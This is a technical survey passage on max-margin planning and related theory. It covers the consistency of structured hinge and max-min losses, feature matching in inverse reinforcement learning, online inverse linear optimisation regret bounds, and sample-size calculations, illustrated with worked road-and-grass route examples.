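Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, prove a necessary condition for the max-margin loss to be consistent when the loss L is symmetric and there are more than two outputs. L must be a distance, and for any three outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃ there must be an output z that lies between each pair, so that L(y₁, y₂) = L(y₁, z) + L(z, y₂), and likewise for the other two pairs.

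If all allowed paths on a map have the same number of cells, the path loss is symmetric, and the condition requires the path z to consist of exactly the cells that at least two of the three paths visit. A cell-by-cell majority vote among any three allowed paths must therefore produce an allowed path. For our three routes, the vote keeps only the start and the goal, so the condition fails.

A road with a series of two-way forks passes the test, because the vote picks one branch at each fork. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove consistency for two binary choices of this kind. We can go further for a planner because costs and losses add up along a path, which makes the hinge loss a sum of ordinary two-class hinge losses, one per fork. The learner then gets every fork right if the features let it set the costs at each fork separately, though a single three-way fork can make this fail.

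The same paper proves consistency for any loss that measures distance along a tree, such as the distance between points on a line. Suppose the three routes are parallel lanes, the loss is how many lanes the planned route is from the demonstrated one, and demonstrators choose the left lane 40% of the time, the middle 30% and the right 30%. The middle lane has the lowest expected loss, 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the left and 1.1 for the right. The expected hinge loss is lowest, at 1.4, when each lane's cost equals its distance from the middle, so the planner takes the best lane. Smoothing the path loss can therefore restore consistency, but only if the loss keeps growing with distance. The smoothed loss in *Learning to Search* levels off at 1 per cell. If it has already levelled off one lane away, all three lanes are equally far apart and consistency fails again, as in the original three-route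 problem.

For any loss that is a distance, the hinge loss is also consistent when one output has a probability of at least one half. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that, even then, the smallest expected hinge loss is exactly twice the smallest expected loss, as with the two routes. If the scores are unrestricted, the smallest expected hinge loss is never more than twice the smallest expected loss for any loss that is a distance. In the bog example, where the features restrict the scores, it is more than nine times as large.

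Requiring a whole path to have a probability of one half is demanding. A driver who independently takes the usual branch 90% of the time at each of seven forks follows the whole usual route only 48% of the time. For separate forks, though, it is enough for one branch to dominate at each fork, again because the hinge loss splits into a sum.

### Comparing the demonstration with mixtures of paths

*Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2020) replaces the hinge loss with one that is consistent even when no output is dominant. The new loss compares the demonstration with mixtures of outputs instead of single outputs.

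For a planner, let q be a random choice among the allowed paths, and let ℓ(q) be the smallest average path loss that any single plan could have if the demonstrations came from q. The max-min loss for demonstration i is

max over q of [ℓ(q) + w·F(pᵢ) − the average of w·F(p) under q].

The structured hinge loss has the same form but replaces ℓ(q) with the average of Lᵢ(p) under q. When q is a single path, ℓ(q) is zero because a plan can match that path, so the demonstration only has to cost no more than that path. An even mixture of our three routes has ℓ(q) = 10/3, so its average cost must exceed the demonstration's by at least that much.

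With equal costs for the three routes, the expected max-min loss is 3.33. If the gravel route costs 0 and the others cost 5, the max-min loss is 0 for gravel demonstrations and 5 for the rest, averaging 3. This is the minimum, and it now equals the best path loss instead of exceeding it, so the learner picks the gravel route.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues also prove that, for symmetric losses,

excess expected loss ≤ C × excess expected max-min loss,

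where "excess" means the amount above the minimum, and C is a number such that every best output has a probability of at least 1/C. For three equally distant routes, C is 3. The condition can fail on a map with lanes. If half of the demonstrators drive on the left and half on the right, the middle lane is as good as either, but nobody demonstrates it, so no finite C works. The paper also gives a weaker condition, which for rankings of M items reduces C from M! to M.

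Their finite-sample theorem bounds the excess loss by a term of order 1/√n, so the floor of 4 in the two-route example would disappear. However, the theorem assumes that the learner can represent certain ideal scores. When all paths have the same length, these scores amount to a cost of 0 for every cell on the best path and 1 for every other cell. Shared weights on cell features usually cannot produce such costs, because two identical stretches of gravel get the same cost even if only one is on the best path. The theorem therefore does not directly cover the planners that maximum margin planning trains.

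The max-min loss is also not an upper bound on the path loss. If the demonstrator takes the gravel but the grass route's cost is lower by 1, the path loss on the two-route map is 5 and the max-min loss is 3. The max-min loss is harder to compute because each training step has to find a mixture of paths, which an ordinary route planner does not return.

In experiments on seven ordinary classification datasets, the new method had a lower test error than the structured support vector machine on five, by at most 1.1 percentage points. On the handwriting data from Taskar's work, both methods had an error of 16.2%.

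### Other consistent surrogates

According to Keshet and colleagues, the ramp loss from London and colleagues' stability bounds is strongly consistent. In the three-route example, its expected value falls to 3 once the gravel route's cost is at least 5 lower than the others'. In the bog example, it falls to 0.5 at s = 25. But the loss is not convex. From s = 0, it falls in both directions, more steeply towards the negative weights that lead the planner up the slopes.

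*Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (2025) proves that, under some further assumptions, a smooth convex surrogate is consistent if it meets one condition. Whenever the same scores minimise the surrogate for two distributions of outputs, both distributions must have the same best outputs. The hinge loss is not smooth, but the three-route example shows how a surrogate can fail this condition, because equal costs are optimal whichever route has the 40%.

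Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, propose a smooth convex loss for structured prediction that compares outputs in pairs. With three equally distant routes, it compares gravel with grass and with sand, and gravel wins each comparison 40 to 30. Mohri and Zhong state that the excess true loss never exceeds the excess surrogate loss. They note that earlier smooth losses of this type had only a square-root guarantee, so an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001 could still allow an excess true loss of order 0.01.

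Our own check suggests that the proof contains an error. It assumes that the scores can give every pair of outputs its best margin at the same time, but the margin between the first and third outputs must equal the margin between the first and second plus the margin between the second and third. Suppose demonstrators choose three routes 38%, 37% and 25% of the time, and every wrong route has a loss of 1. With the paper's one-sided loss and a logistic tail, scores that tie the first two routes can have an excess surrogate loss of only 0.0011. An arbitrarily small change to these scores then makes the planner take the 37% route, whose excess true loss is 0.01. Minimising the surrogate loss still ranks the 38% route first, which is correct, but the claimed linear guarantee does not hold.

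The theorem also requires that the scores can take any values on any input, and linear costs on shared features do not meet this requirement. Because the loss sums over all pairs of outputs, Mohri and Zhong estimate its gradient by sampling. They report a 23-fold speed-up over structured support vector machines on a sequence-tagging task with many tags.

### How much the gap matters

The main reasons to keep the hinge loss are practical. As Ratliff and colleagues emphasise, the training objective is convex and requires only a planner, so learning can use existing work on fast route search. If demonstrators follow one route 98% of the time and otherwise take a separate route with a loss of 5 cells, the best expected path loss is 0.1 cells and the smallest expected hinge loss is 0.2. A gap of 0.1 cells is little reason to give up convexity. The equal error rates on the handwriting data also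 suggest that inconsistency can be harmless in practice.

This defence depends on the features as well as on the demonstrator. The driver in the bog example is completely predictable from what he can see, yet the learned planner is wrong on nine maps out of ten. Before switching to a different surrogate, it would be worth checking whether the demonstrations with the largest hinge losses depend on something the features leave out.

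Ratliff and colleagues also have a remedy for small inconsistencies, such as passing an obstacle too closely. Instead of requiring the demonstrated path itself to be the cheapest, they require this of the cheapest path within a corridor around it. The corresponding loss is

min over corridor paths of w·F(p) − min over all allowed paths of [w·F(p) − Lᵢ(p)].

This still bounds the path loss, because the planned path costs no more than any path in the corridor. If the corridor contains only the demonstration, we get the hinge loss, and if it contains every allowed path, we get the ramp loss. Widening the corridor therefore brings the bound closer to the path loss but makes it non-convex. Ratliff and colleagues report that when they trained on more than a few examples, the resulting local minima were all quite satisfactory.

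### Imitating a path is not the same as recovering its costs

All of these losses measure a cost function by the paths it produces. The ideal costs for the max-min loss are 0 on the best path and 1 everywhere else, which could hardly match any driver's real preferences about the terrain. Ratliff and colleagues stated in 2006 that their goal was a policy close to the demonstrated one. A small bound on path loss is evidence that the planner has achieved this, but it does not show that it has found the demonstrator's true costs.

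The road and grass map from earlier illustrates the difference. Suppose the demonstrator's true costs are 1 per road cell and 2 per grass cell. With a lower limit of 0.1, maximum margin planning learns costs of 0.1 and 1.16. On the training map, the road has the lowest total cost under both cost functions. On a new map where the choice is between 20 road cells and 5 grass cells, the grass route has the lower total under the true costs (10 against 20), but the road has the lower total under the learned costs (2 against 5.8).

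| Map | Costs | Road route | Grass route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training map | true | 8 | 10 | road |
| Training map | learned | 0.8 | 5.8 | road |
| New map | true | 20 | 10 | grass |
| New map | learned | 2 | 5.8 | road |

A grass cell is as bad as 2 road cells for the demonstrator and 11.6 for the planner. If one in a thousand maps from the source is like the new one, this disagreement adds only 0.02 cells to the expected path loss, so the bound can be very good even when the learned costs are badly wrong.

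The error matters when someone uses the costs for another purpose. If an engineer adds a fuel charge of 1 per cell, the grass route has the lower true cost on the training map, at 15 against 16 for the road. The road still has the lower learned cost, at 8.8 against 10.8 for the grass route.

More varied demonstrations can narrow the range of possible costs. If the demonstrator takes a 9-cell road to avoid 5 grass cells but crosses the grass when the road is 11 cells long, a grass cell must cost between 1.8 and 2.2 times as much as a road cell. But some costs remain unknown however many maps we collect. If every route on every map crosses a river over exactly one bridge cell, changing the cost of that cell from 1 to 1,000 would not change any plan.

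## Margins in inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimisation

A bound on path loss limits how far the planner strays from the demonstrated route. Several related methods have a different aim. They allow the planner to take another route, provided that it is nearly as good by the demonstrator's own standards. Some of their guarantees also depend on a margin or gap, but this is not always the cost advantage of a demonstrated path. (Derivations, examples and arithmetic in this section are our own unless we name a source.)

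### Matching feature totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the demonstrator's reward in each state is w*·φ, where the features φ are between 0 and 1 and the unknown weights w* have absolute values that add up to at most 1. The learner works in a single Markov decision process. If its policy has the same average feature totals as the demonstrator's, both policies have the same value under every weight vector, including w*, so the learner doesn't need to find w*.

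Later steps count for less in the totals. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weights of all steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. We call this sum H because it plays the same role as the length of the longest path.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds weights of norm at most 1 under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the largest possible margin. It then adds the best policy for those weights to the list. When the margin has fallen to ε, some mixture of the listed policies has a value within ε of the demonstrator's. A large margin here means the learner has not yet matched the demonstrator, whereas in maximum margin planning a large margin is desirable.

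Each independent sample is one demonstrated run. Abbeel and Ng prove that the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ (2dH²/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

The factor d arises because the algorithm matches the totals in Euclidean distance. For this, each of the d totals must be accurate to within ε/(2√d), and Hoeffding's inequality then gives exactly this formula. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume non-negative weights that add up to 1, so an error of about ε in each total is acceptable. If the learner's computations are exact, they need only

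n ≥ (18H²/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment had 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99. For a shortfall of at most 10 out of a maximum possible value of 100, the first formula requires about 100,000 runs and the second about 14,000. Syed and Schapire believed their sample-size analysis also applies to the older algorithm.

Matching totals is different from matching paths. In the earlier two-route example, where 60% of demonstrators take the gravel and 40% the grass, a planner can match the totals by choosing a route at random in the same proportions. Its expected path loss is 2.4 cells, compared with 2 for always taking the gravel. A second road with the same features as the demonstrated one causes no difficulty for matching totals, because both roads have the same value.

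Syed and Schapire's planner can also do better than the demonstrator. They treat the problem as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make that policy look worst relative to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator crosses 12 road cells and 6 grass cells, and another route crosses 9 and 4. If the costs per road cell and per grass cell are non-negative and add up to 1, the other route is cheaper by at least 2. Maximum margin planning would count this improvement as an error.

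Neither theorem covers new maps. We could combine all maps from a source into one decision process whose first random event picks the map, but the learner would then have to compute a policy's average feature totals over maps it has never seen.

### Separating the best action from the others

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea of a margin to single actions. They know the demonstrator's action in every state, but have to estimate the probabilities of each action's outcomes from observed moves. Every state has its own reward, so the number of states, N, is also the number of features. (They write n for N.)

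For a state s and an action a, let f(s,a) be the vector of changes in expected discounted visits to each state when the agent takes the demonstrator's action at s instead of a and follows the demonstrator's policy afterwards. A reward vector r makes that policy optimal exactly when it satisfies the Bellman conditions, r·f(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action a other than the demonstrator's. A margin of β means that some reward vector whose entries have absolute values summing to 1 satisfies r·f(s,a) ≥ β for all of these pairs.

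If the conditions hold only with ties, even a tiny estimation error can make them impossible to satisfy, and no finite number of samples is enough. With a positive β, the learner minimises ‖r‖₁ subject to r·f̂(s,a) ≥ 1, where f̂ is the estimate of f. If no entry of f̂ is wrong by more than e, the true rewards can be scaled up to satisfy the estimated conditions, so the learned vector has ‖r‖₁ ≤ 1/(β − e). Its true advantage is therefore at least 1 − e/(β − e), which is non-negative when e ≤ β/2.

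The required number of samples grows in proportion to (N²/β²) ln(Nk), for k actions, and can be very large even for tiny problems. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes simulations with seven states, seven actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and a β of about 0.0032. For these simulations, Komanduru and Honorio's theorem requires at least 1.4 billion samples when δ = 0.05. Part of the excess comes from bounding each estimated probability separately and adding N worst-case errors. A direct bound on the sum of the errors replaces N² with N.

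The outcome of each move on a grid is known, so a planner can compute f exactly and needs no samples of this kind. The theorem deals with uncertainty about how terrain affects movement, while the bounds for maximum margin planning deal with not knowing which maps will come next.

### Training with known costs

*Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) studies problems where the true costs are observed afterwards, as when a navigation service records actual travel times, which it can often do. For route planning, each training example consists of features, such as the weather and the time of day, and the true cost of every road segment. The learner predicts the costs, and an optimiser chooses the route. The SPO ("smart predict-then-optimise") loss is that route's true cost minus the lowest true cost of any route.

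For route choice, their bound contains the logarithm of the number of routes and the product of the number of features and the number of road segments. The product appears because each segment has its own weights. Maximum margin planning shares d weights among all cells, and the same proof then gives a bound on the path loss itself:

expected path loss ≤ training path loss + 2M√(2d ln(nK²)/n) + M√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

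where M is the largest possible path loss and K is the largest number of allowed paths on any map. To see why, note that each pair of paths on a training map divides the weight vectors into those that favour one path and those that favour the other. The n maps together divide them into at most (nK²)ᵈ groups, ignoring ties, and all the weights in a group plan the same routes. We can therefore count groups rather than weight vectors.

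This bound requires neither a margin nor a hinge loss, which stays high when demonstrators disagree. But finding the weights with the lowest training path loss is hard, and the logarithm of K still grows with path length. With 10 features and up to 8¹⁰⁰ paths, the first of the two added terms alone exceeds M until there are about 34,000 demonstrations.

El Balghiti and colleagues also prove a margin bound for decision sets with curved boundaries, such as a disc. The best point in a disc changes smoothly with the predicted costs, except when those costs are near zero and a tiny change can move the best point to the opposite side. Their margin is the distance of the predicted cost vector from zero. The bound contains the complexity of the cost predictions divided by this margin, and does not depend on the number of possible decisions.

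For routes, however, the best choice can change abruptly wherever two routes tie for the lowest cost, even if every cost is far from zero. A comparable margin would be the smallest change in cell costs that creates such a tie. The 2019 paper leaves the extension to such decision sets as a challenge.

The SPO loss is not convex, so practitioners minimise a convex surrogate, SPO+. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) gives conditions under which a nearly minimal SPO+ loss guarantees a nearly minimal true cost. The structured hinge loss can lack this kind of consistency, but training with SPO+ requires the true costs, which a traced route does not provide.

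### What demonstrations alone can determine

Inverse linear optimisation infers a linear cost function from optimal choices alone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues point out that its usual training loss is the SPO loss with the two cost functions swapped. The SPO loss evaluates the planned path under the true weights w*. The suboptimality loss evaluates the demonstrated path under the learned weights:

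w·F(pᵢ) − minₚ w·F(p).

We can compute the suboptimality loss without knowing w*, and it is convex in w. It is the structured hinge loss without the path loss, so zero weights always achieve a loss of zero. Excluding zero weights does not solve this. If every route crosses exactly one bridge cell, a learner can put all its weight on the bridge feature. All routes then have the same cost, so the suboptimality loss is zero even though the learner has learned nothing about the rest of the terrain. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' loss-augmented version adds a distance between paths, which restores the requirement that alternatives cost more than the demonstrated path.

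When the demonstrations are consistent, the weights that explain them form a cone. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues choose the incenter, the direction in the cone with the largest angle to its boundary. On the road and grass map, the weights (0, 1) are 32 degrees from the direction in which the grass route ties with the road. The circumcenter instead minimises the largest angle to any consistent weight vector, which protects against the worst possible w* rather than errors in the data. Finding the circumcenter involves an NP-hard problem, whereas the incenter can be found by solving a convex one.

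### Why a gap can stop regret from growing

Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, study a learner that plans p̂ₜ with weights wₜ and then sees the demonstrator's choice pₜ. (Their n is the number of features, and their T is our n.) They add the suboptimality loss under wₜ to the extra cost of the planned path under w*. With aₜ = F(pₜ) − F(p̂ₜ), the sum is

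aₜ·(wₜ − w*) = [wₜ·F(pₜ) − wₜ·F(p̂ₜ)] + [w*·F(p̂ₜ) − w*·F(pₜ)].

Both brackets are nonnegative if the demonstrator chooses optimally. A learner that adapts its step size to past corrections keeps the total U of these sums below C√(Σₜ‖aₜ‖²), where C depends on the range of permitted weights. No correction is longer than A, the greatest length of a feature difference, so U is at most CA√n.

The gap condition is

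w*·ΔF(p) ≥ Δ‖ΔF(p)‖  for every allowed path p in every round.

This margin requirement resembles the loss-scaled margin, but the required advantage grows with the feature difference instead of the path loss. For weights of norm 1, it is the same as the incenter's requirement, but applied to the true weights.

Under this condition, every non-zero correction comes with a real loss. The loss in round t is at least Δ‖aₜ‖, and therefore at least (Δ/A)‖aₜ‖². Adding up the rounds gives

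U ≤ C√(Σₜ‖aₜ‖²) ≤ C√(AU/Δ),  and so  U ≤ C²A/Δ.

Rounds that the learner gets right add nothing to the sum under the square root, so the total appears on both sides of the inequality and must stay below a fixed limit. Sakaue and colleagues use this self-bounding argument but square the gap inequality, which gives a limit proportional to 1/Δ². Multiplying by A/Δ instead gives a better limit, proportional to 1/Δ.

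The √(n ln n) regret bound for maximum margin planning grows with n even for separable demonstrations, because its proof adds a term for the longest possible correction and another for the penalty in every round. The perceptron bound of (A‖w*‖)² includes neither of these per-round terms and does not grow with n.

We can obtain a similar result for the hinge loss of maximum margin planning. Drop the penalty, adapt the step size, keep the weights within norm 2‖w*‖ and compare them with 2w* instead of w*. Let qₜ be the path with the lowest cost minus loss, and let aₜ now be F(pₜ) − F(qₜ). If w* satisfies every margin requirement,

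aₜ·(wₜ − 2w*) ≥ hₜ(wₜ) + Lₜ(qₜ).

If every alternative has a path loss of at least 1, the argument above gives a total hinge loss of at most 32(A‖w*‖)², for any number of rounds. On the road and grass map this bound is 2,848, which is lower than our √(n ln n) bound only after about 4,800 rounds.

A gap is plausible when costs and path features are whole numbers. As Sakaue and colleagues explain, two different totals then differ by at least 1, so a unique best path has a gap of at least 1/A. If the true costs are 1 for road and 2 for grass, the guaranteed minimum gap on the example map is 0.11 and the actual gap is 0.21.

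With continuous features, a source of maps will eventually produce a near-tie. If the chance of a gap below Δ is proportional to Δ, the smallest gap among n maps is typically about 1/n, and setting Δ to that gap makes the bound C²A/Δ grow in proportion to n. We can instead choose a larger Δ and treat the maps with gaps below it separately. These maps add an amount proportional to nΔ to the sum of squared corrections, so choosing Δ near n^(−1/3) gives a total loss of order n^(1/3).

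### Finite regret without a gap

Near-ties should matter less if we count only the extra true cost, since the wrong path in a near-tie has nearly the same true cost as the right one. Several newer results need no gap. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a bound proportional to d ln n. It also covers suboptimal demonstrators by adding the term √(V d ln n), where V is the total extra cost of their choices.

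*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) removed the growth with n for M-convex sets, in which one can swap single elements between two choices to get two other valid choices. Spanning trees have this property, but paths generally do not, because swapping one cell between two separate routes leaves both invalid. The paper left open whether arbitrary sets allow a bound independent of n and polynomial in d.

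Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give such a limit with an efficient algorithm in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*. They credit an earlier O(d) bound to Dewasurendra, whose method becomes impractical as d grows. They report that an AI system called Cogentic found their main result and that they verified the proofs themselves.

Their learner keeps a matrix Qₜ that records how much it has learned about each direction in weight space. It takes long steps in unexplored directions and short ones in familiar directions. Let vₜ be the normalised feature difference in round t, sₜ² = vₜ·Qₜ⁻¹vₜ, and rₜ the component of the weight error along vₜ. The squared distance to w*, measured with Qₜ, changes according to

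Dₜ₊₁² ≤ Dₜ² − αrₜ + α²sₜ²,

where α is a constant step size. The total of rₜ is therefore limited if the total of sₜ² is. Older proofs tracked the logarithm of the determinant of Qₜ, which can grow for ever and contributes the ln n. Cai and colleagues instead track the trace of Qₜ^(−1/2). This starts at d, falls by at least a constant times sₜ² in each round and cannot go below zero.

In our notation, the total extra cost under w* is at most 6√3·dA‖w*‖. If w* also satisfies the loss-scaled margin, the extra cost is never less than the path loss, so the same limit applies to the total path loss. The bound grows linearly with A‖w*‖, while the perceptron bound grows with its square. The difference matters for near-copies. When we added the near-copy to the road and grass map and required a fixed margin, ‖w*‖ had to rise to 10. The new bound then limits the total number of wrong routes to 1,961,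 so it becomes informative after that many rounds, compared with about 238,000 for the √(n ln n) bound on the same problem.

This also gives a faster rate on new maps. If we pick one of the n weight vectors at random, its expected extra cost, averaged over training sets, is at most 6√3·dA‖w*‖/n. This is lower than Zhang's general bound of √2·A‖w*‖/√n once n exceeds 54d², which is 5,400 demonstrations for 10 features.

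The algorithm places no restriction on the weights, so a route planner would have to handle negative costs. The demonstrated path must cost no more than the planned one under w*, though the demonstrator need not be optimal. If the demonstrator crosses 12 cells of grass and the planner finds a path that crosses only 8, this condition fails.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) improves the regret bound's dependence on the number of features, d, to √d, which matches the known lower bound up to a constant. The constant is 2²¹, so the bound is lower than that of Cai and colleagues only when there are more than about ten billion features. The method compares the available actions directly instead of learning a single cost function, so it produces no cost function for a route planner to use.

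Sakaue also describes a 2026 result by Kitaoka that suits terrain classes better, because path features are whole numbers when every cell belongs to exactly one class. The result guarantees finitely many mistakes if the actions are bounded whole-number vectors, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the best action is unique.

### What each margin separates

The guarantees differ in the quantities they bound as well as in their margins. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that earlier work used various performance measures, and describes a newer approach that estimates all the cost functions that fit the demonstrator's behaviour instead of choosing one.

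| Work | One sample or round | What the margin separates | What the theorem limits | Features or states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | a map and its demonstrated path | the demonstration from each alternative, per unit of path loss | path loss | no direct dependence on d |
| Abbeel and Ng | a run in one decision process | the demonstrator's feature totals from those of earlier policies | shortfall in true value | d ln d samples |
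| Komanduru and Honorio | an observed move | the best action in each state from the others | errors in the Bellman conditions | N² ln(Nk) samples |
| El Balghiti and colleagues | features and true costs | predicted costs from zero | excess true cost | through the complexity of the predictions |
| Sakaue and colleagues | a choice from a set of actions | the chosen action from the others, per unit of feature distance | total loss over all rounds | no direct dependence on d |
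| Cai and colleagues | a choice from a set of actions | no margin needed | total extra true cost | proportional to d |

The same map can have a large margin by one definition and none by another. The next table uses the road and grass map, with weights of 0 for road and 1 for grass. Its last column gives the Euclidean length of the smallest change in cell costs that makes another route tie with the demonstration.

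| Allowed routes | Loss-scaled margin | Gap per unit of feature distance | Change needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original three | 1 | 0.53 | 1.26 |
| with the near-copy, its edge cell counted as a full error | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| with a parallel road of eight cells | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

The gap stays the same in all three rows because it depends on features, not positions. The near-copy's cost advantage is small, but so is its feature difference, and the parallel road has no feature difference. A planner that chooses the parallel road therefore has no regret under w*, although its path loss is 8.

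## The bounds in numbers, set against the experiments

In the last table, counting the near-copy's edge cell as a full error cut the loss-scaled margin to a tenth. A drop of about that size raises the number of demonstrations that the regret bound requires from about 5,000 to more than half a million. In the 2006 experiments, however, the planner found sensible routes after a single demonstration. (Derivations, examples and arithmetic in this section are our own unless we name a source.)

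### How many demonstrations the regret bound requires

For separable demonstrations with non-negative features and R = 1, the regret bound limits the average per-step loss to 2‖w*‖√((1 + ln n)/n). Suppose we want this limit to be 0.1, or one wrong cell in ten. Replacing ‖w*‖ with 1/γ and rearranging gives

n = (400/γ²)(1 + ln n).

For γ = 0.86, the margin on the road and grass map, 400/γ² is 541 and 1 + ln n is 9.55 at the solution, so n is about 5,200. For γ = 0.1, the two factors are 40,000 and 14.25, so n is about 570,000. The margin on the same map falls to roughly 0.1 when we add the near-copy and do not smooth the loss.

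Both figures are too low for a full guarantee. If features can be negative, including the regulariser's share of the gradient raises the constant from 2 to 2√2. Bounding the expected loss on new maps, rather than the average loss during the run, also adds a confidence term.

| What the calculation includes | γ = 0.86 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| leading term, non-negative features | 5,200 | 570,000 |
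| leading term, features of either sign | 11,200 | 1.2 million |
| non-negative features, with confidence term (δ = 0.05) | 11,500 | 910,000 |
| features of either sign, with confidence term | 22,500 | 1.9 million |

Even the leading term is vacuous until there are about 22 demonstrations for the larger margin and 3,700 for the smaller. The factor 1 + ln n accounts for much of the number of demonstrations needed. Zhang's leave-one-out bound lacks this factor, so it requires only 541 demonstrations for the larger margin and 40,000 for the smaller, although it bounds the loss averaged over training sets.

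We cannot do the same calculation for the 2003 theorem of Taskar and colleagues, because they leave its constant K unspecified. For 600 words of eight letters, with Rₑ/γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.30√K, which is informative if K is 1 but vacuous if K is 12. Whatever K is, going from 600 words to 5,500 makes the term 2.8 times smaller.

### One demonstrated path in 2006

Ratliff and colleagues used one satellite image to train their first planner on two behaviours, following a road and keeping to the trees. For each behaviour, they drew a single path in one region of the map, learned a cost function from it, and ran A-star in a separate region. The planner showed the matching behaviour both times.

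The second experiment used laser readings from a helicopter sweep. On held-out terrain, the planned path often matched the desired one well. When it did not, it still avoided buildings and grass and kept to the roads. The researchers also tried labelling regions by hand as low, medium or high cost and fitting a regression to the labels. The person labelling knew how the planner worked, could revise the labels after seeing the results, and had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning. The resulting cost maps looked right, but the planned paths were significantly worse.

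The 2006 paper presents these results as pictures and a plot of held-out loss, so we cannot say exactly how far the bound was from the true value. The bound was certainly vacuous for the first experiment, because with n = 1 it is 2/γ, which is below 1 only if γ exceeds 2.

### Handwritten words in 2007

In the letter-recognition experiment, Ratliff and colleagues trained on 600 words and tested on 5,500. Their average error over ten splits of the data was 0.20, statistically equivalent to the earlier result of Taskar and colleagues. All ten runs together took under 17 seconds. When they trained on 5,500 words and tested on 600, the error fell to 0.13.

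Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich explain in *Optical Character Recognition Using Subgradient Methods Maximum Margin Structured Classification* that the training set had been small because earlier methods needed too much memory for the full data. They add that their error of 0.13 with a linear kernel is about the same as earlier researchers reported for quadratic and cubic kernels on 600 words. Using nine times as much data therefore reduced the error about as much as using a much richer set of features.

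Between the two training sizes, the leading term of the regret bound shrinks by a factor of 2.7, while the error shrank by a factor of 1.5. These numbers are consistent because the bound also contains the training loss, which more data does not necessarily reduce. We cannot compute the bound itself because the paper does not report the weight norm or the margin.

The theory did little to constrain one published experiment, which set the regularisation constant to λ = 1/(200n). With this value, the term A²/(λn) in the leave-one-out bound becomes 200A², which does not shrink as n grows. For eight-letter words, the bound is vacuous unless A is below 0.2. The error still fell with more data, perhaps because a limited number of small steps kept the weights from growing much.

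### Where the theorem and the experiments differ

| | Regret theorem | 2006 planning | 2007 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in training | hinge loss | squared hinge loss | hinge loss |
| Weight of each example | equal | hinge loss divided by path length | equal |
| Update | one example at a time | all examples at every step | one example at a time |
| Weights used | average over one pass | last | lowest training objective |
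| Test problems | independent draws | another region of the same map | held-out words |

The squared loss is the easiest difference to handle. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the square root of a bound on the expected squared loss is a bound on the expected loss. To guarantee an expected per-step loss of 0.1 this way, we need to bring the expected squared loss below 0.01. The length normalisation only replaces H with the ratio of path lengths, as in the earlier derivation. Batch training can also be handled, because leave-one-out arguments apply to the minimiser of a batch objective.

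The sampling is harder to fix, because two regions of one map are not independent draws. The planner may have done well partly because the test region was similar to the training region. A theorem that assumes independent maps cannot show whether this happened, however small its constants.

### Why so few demonstrations can be enough

The bound is loose partly because it assumes worst-case feature differences. On the road and grass map, replacing the general limit with the actual greatest difference of 9.4 reduces the number of demonstrations required for γ = 0.86 from 5,200 to 3,400. This explains only a small part of the gap.

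The number of features matters far more. Suppose the learner returns the smallest weights that satisfy every margin requirement on its n training maps, and that some weight vector satisfies the requirements on every map the source can produce. The same problem with n + 1 maps is convex, so its solution depends on at most d of them, where d is the number of weights, and removing any other map would not change it. If we leave out one map at random, the chance that it is one of those d is at most d/(n + 1). If it is not one of them, the weights learned from the remaining maps satisfy its margin requirements, and the path loss on it is zero.

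The chance of any path loss on a new map, averaged over training sets, is therefore at most d/(n + 1). The road and grass map has two features, so 19 demonstrations are enough to bring it down to 0.1. The margin does not appear in the bound, so the near-copy does not affect it.

Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, use the same property of convex problems to prove a version that holds with high probability. (Their T is the number of demonstrations, our n.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of excluding the demonstrator's choice on a new problem is at most

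2(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The formula follows from an exact condition on binomial probabilities, which requires fewer demonstrations. For two features, a failure chance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 100 demonstrations and the exact condition 46. For ten features, they require 260 and about 150. The theorem covers weights that make every demonstrated choice optimal, but its proof also works for the loss-scaled margin because each map still contributes a convex set of permitted weights.

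This guarantee is far better than the regret bound's, but it still does not explain the 2006 result. It provides no information when there are fewer demonstrations than features, and the first experiment had one demonstration and at least ten features (five colour classes and their smoothed copies).

The most likely explanation for that experiment's result is that the terrain was easy. On the road and grass map, the planner takes the demonstrated route whenever a grass cell costs more than 1.6 times as much as a road cell. About 36% of all directions for non-negative weights meet this condition, so one correction can easily be enough. If most maps offer a similar choice between an obvious road and clearly bad ground, the planner learns very little from later demonstrations. The theorem also has to cover sources where every map contains a new trade-off.

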